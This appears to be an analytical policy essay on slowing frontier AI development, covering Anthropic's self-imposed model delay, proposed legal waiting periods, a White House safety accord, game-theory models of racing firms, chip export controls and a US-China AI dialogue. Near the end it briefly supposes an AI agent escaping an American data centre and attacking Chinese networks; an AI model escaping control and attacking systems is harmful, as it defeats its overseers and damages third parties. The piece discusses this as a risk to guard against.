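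Anthropic has taken some steps alone, but it asks for stronger ones only if they bind everyone:

| Measure | Anthropic alone | Anthropic's proposal for all |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Works with them now | The same at every frontier developer |
| Wait before a new frontier model helps build its successor | 14 days, with safety work exempt | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
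| Training | Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, to January | No training or release of stronger models unless safeguards meet set standards |
| Full pause | None | Only if leading developers in several countries stop on the same terms |

All the proposals come from Amodei's November essay except the condition on a full pause, which Fortune reported in June. In November Amodei rejected a pause but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

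The proposed legal waiting period is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. That difference fairly reflects how cautious the company thinks it can be while its competitors are free to continue.

The six-week delay is still significant. It equals about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. Dozens of its technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others will follow, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or that careful companies would do well under future laws.

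The delay changes little for the country as a whole as long as other companies continue. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

In June, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, Altman said publicly, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He did not promise that OpenAI would slow down alone, though it held back a model that month after poor safety results. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay, but Alberto reports a specific commitment only from Altman.

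Thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have had less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That is a problem for any later speed limit, because Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the main way to verify one.

The employees' July statement committed their companies to even less. Its signers asked for tools to slow automated research, not for a slowdown, so someone could sign it and still want development to continue at full speed in the meantime.

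Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) discusses how to reduce that risk.

Others object to who would be in charge. Karpf points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow. A common limit on the pace of development could benefit Anthropic by making it harder for others to overtake. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries instead about officials with the power to switch AI off, whom nobody has "aligned". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

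### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties for breaking the agreement.

The accord could make AI safer at a given speed, because an auditor may find a weakness that a company missed. But in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race, because each company still chooses how much compute to put into capability research and gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord's most useful contribution to pacing may be indirect, since governments will find it easier to check a speed limit later if auditors are already a normal part of AI development.

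Trump has shown no interest in such a limit. When Trump dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, Altman suggested that agreeing to one could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. Over the following weeks, the Trump administration tightened the rules on renting chips to China. The administration has therefore been trying to lengthen the American lead while declining to use any of it to slow down.

A longer lead might eventually persuade people to slow down, but nobody seems to know how long it would have to be. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and got no clear answer. She argues that the fear of losing to China rests less on model capabilities than on impressions of Chinese strength in talent, electricity and data. Some of these impressions are wrong or irrelevant. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions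 in 2019, for example, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's abundant electricity has limited use without advanced chips.

If Qian is right, people would find another reason to delay a limit on the speed of AI development even if the lead grew by another six months. Supporters of export controls could answer her by saying in advance how large a lead they would need before accepting such a limit.

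### When capabilities are hidden

Companies that want to slow down together still need to know whether the others are slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose work Gan summarises, study two firms that advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. They find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when the firms can't see each other's capabilities.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a game of this kind between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. While the frontier is above the safety threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster at any moment grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold, but more and more slowly.

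Two evenly matched firms both pause if they are only a little above the threshold, which gives safety time to catch up, but both race if they are far above it. This is probably because safety would then take very long to catch up, and going further adds little to a hazard that is already high. If the hazard is low compared with the profits, the firms cannot sustain permanent joint pacing at all. The result supports slowing down early, before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

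Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to slow down together, because each firm slows down only while it believes the other is doing the same. If a firm can't see its rival's capability, it may discover a breach only after the rival has a useful head start, and it may mistake an honest rival for a cheat. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether their rivals have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

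Holding models back for longer before release would protect the American lead, but it would also make it harder for developers to see how capable their rivals' models are. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem between American companies if they had enough access. Solving it between countries would take something like the measures the Institute for Progress recommends in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, which include a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens inside, and better ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign compute. The think tank also recommends extending the American lead.

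### How export controls could backfire

Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips. Hindustan Times reports that the bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* suggests that the switch may be hard to reverse.

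The domestic share of China's chips can rise without any increase in production, because it also rises when imports fall. Chinese production still has serious problems. The memory maker CXMT can use only a fifth of the advanced memory it produces, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's installed AI compute at the end of 2027. Triolo calls 2027 critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. So the controls probably lengthen the lead for the next year or two. Their effect after that is less certain, so anyone who wants to use the lead for safety has reason to do it soon.

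The controls also make cooperation harder. According to Alberto, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft.

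Amodei's plan openly aims to keep China behind, which Chinese officials could reasonably see as hostile, yet its last step asks for China's help with safety. He could reply that the two countries share an interest in avoiding disaster whatever they think of each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. A government that feared permanent inferiority might take more risks with AI, which would undo some of the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

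The wish for a longer lead can also justify faster AI development at home. Qian notes that the United States can widen the gap by restricting China or by advancing its own AI, including through AI that improves itself, which is the kind of progress Amodei most wants to limit. A politician who accepts that the lead must grow before anyone slows down can therefore support speeding up now.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

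The United States and China did agree to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

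Amodei praised the hotline in his November essay, though he still wants to keep the export controls.

A hotline between the US and China is easier to agree on than a limit on the pace of AI development because neither country has to give up any of its position. If an AI agent escaped from an American data centre and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning could help Beijing contain the agent and avoid mistaking the attack for a deliberate one. But each government would still decide for itself how fast to build the next agent.
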